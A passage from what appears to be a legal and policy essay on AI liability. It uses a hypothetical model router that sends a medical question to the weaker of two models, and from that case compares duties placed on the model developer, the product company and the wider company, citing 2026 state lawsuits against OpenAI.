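The two-day limit in the fourth clause reflects the shortest deadlines for incident reports. The second clause allows urgent changes because a supplier that finds a dangerous fault should not have to wait 30 days to fix it. Large suppliers may refuse the seventh clause or cap the amount. A cap would limit what the product company can recover, but not what it owes the user.

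A small customer may have to accept the router operator's standard terms. It can still limit the router to a named subset of models, keep a copy of every routing field it receives and avoid promising its own users a particular model.

### Where the duties should attach

Liability rules decide who pays after an injury. People also disagree about who should have to prevent it, and a single case helps compare the three positions.

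Suppose an assistant routes questions between two models. According to their system cards, Model A often misses dangerous drug combinations and Model B performs well on them, so the router should send medical questions to Model B. A user asks what she can take for a sore knee alongside her "usual tablets", which she named earlier in the conversation. The router classifies this as small talk and picks Model A, which recommends a painkiller that is dangerous with those tablets, the kind of error its system card had disclosed.

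**Duties on the model.** The EU's rules on systemic risk and the transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois attach duties to the model, and the Carrier complaint treats the model the same way. Dangerous abilities come from training and are present in every product that uses the model. Only the developer can retrain the model or inspect its weights, and one thorough evaluation can protect the users of thousands of products.

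In the test case, though, Model A's developer had tested the model and published its weakness. A defender of this approach could say that the developer should also have trained Model A to decline questions about medicines. That would have prevented this injury but made the model less useful in products that never route medical questions to it.

**Duties on the product.** Chaturvedi and colleagues call it "a common misconception" to treat the model as the object of governance. They describe four groups that shape a deployed system: the people who supply the model, build software around it, put it to use and oversee it. Eight US states took a similar approach in October 2026, when they sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under consumer protection laws (Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026)). Users deal with the product, and its routing can change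 how often they are harmed even if every model stays the same.

In the test case, the product gave dangerous advice, so the product company has to explain why its tests missed the routing error. However, the company may be unable to examine the product's parts. A firm with 20 employees cannot test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be wasteful for every customer of that model to try. Developers should therefore do the capability testing, but the product company should still test its own routing.

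**Duties on the company.** The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, comes closest to this position in the suit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though it concerns the attack on Hugging Face, not routed answers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta blamed an "internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to change the company's practices and take profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

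A company-wide duty covers released models, unreleased ones and the routers between them, so a company can't avoid it by renaming a model or moving a safeguard elsewhere in the system. If one company ran everything in the test case, a single duty to test the router and keep records would cover the failure.

Responsibility is harder to assign if three companies supplied the two models and the router, because someone has to decide which company's duty covers the mistake. Even one brand can include several companies. West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A broad duty is also hard to enforce without detailed records. In his complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering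 of publicly available information".

The product is the best starting point for compensation because the injured user can identify the company behind it without seeing a log. The directive largely takes this approach. In the test case, the user would claim against the product company, which could seek a contribution from the router operator if the router was defective. Model A's developer could point to its published warning and argue that the product's design caused the harm. The warning alone would not rule out the developer's liability, since a documented fault can still make a model less safe than people are entitled to expect.

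The product company and the router operator would probably argue over whether one misread question makes a router defective. Every router makes some mistakes, and the directive does not require perfection. A court would want to know how often this router missed medical questions, whether it read the earlier messages that named the tablets, and whether its operator had warned customers not to rely on it for safety. If the operator had given that warning, the product company would have trouble shifting the cost to the operator.
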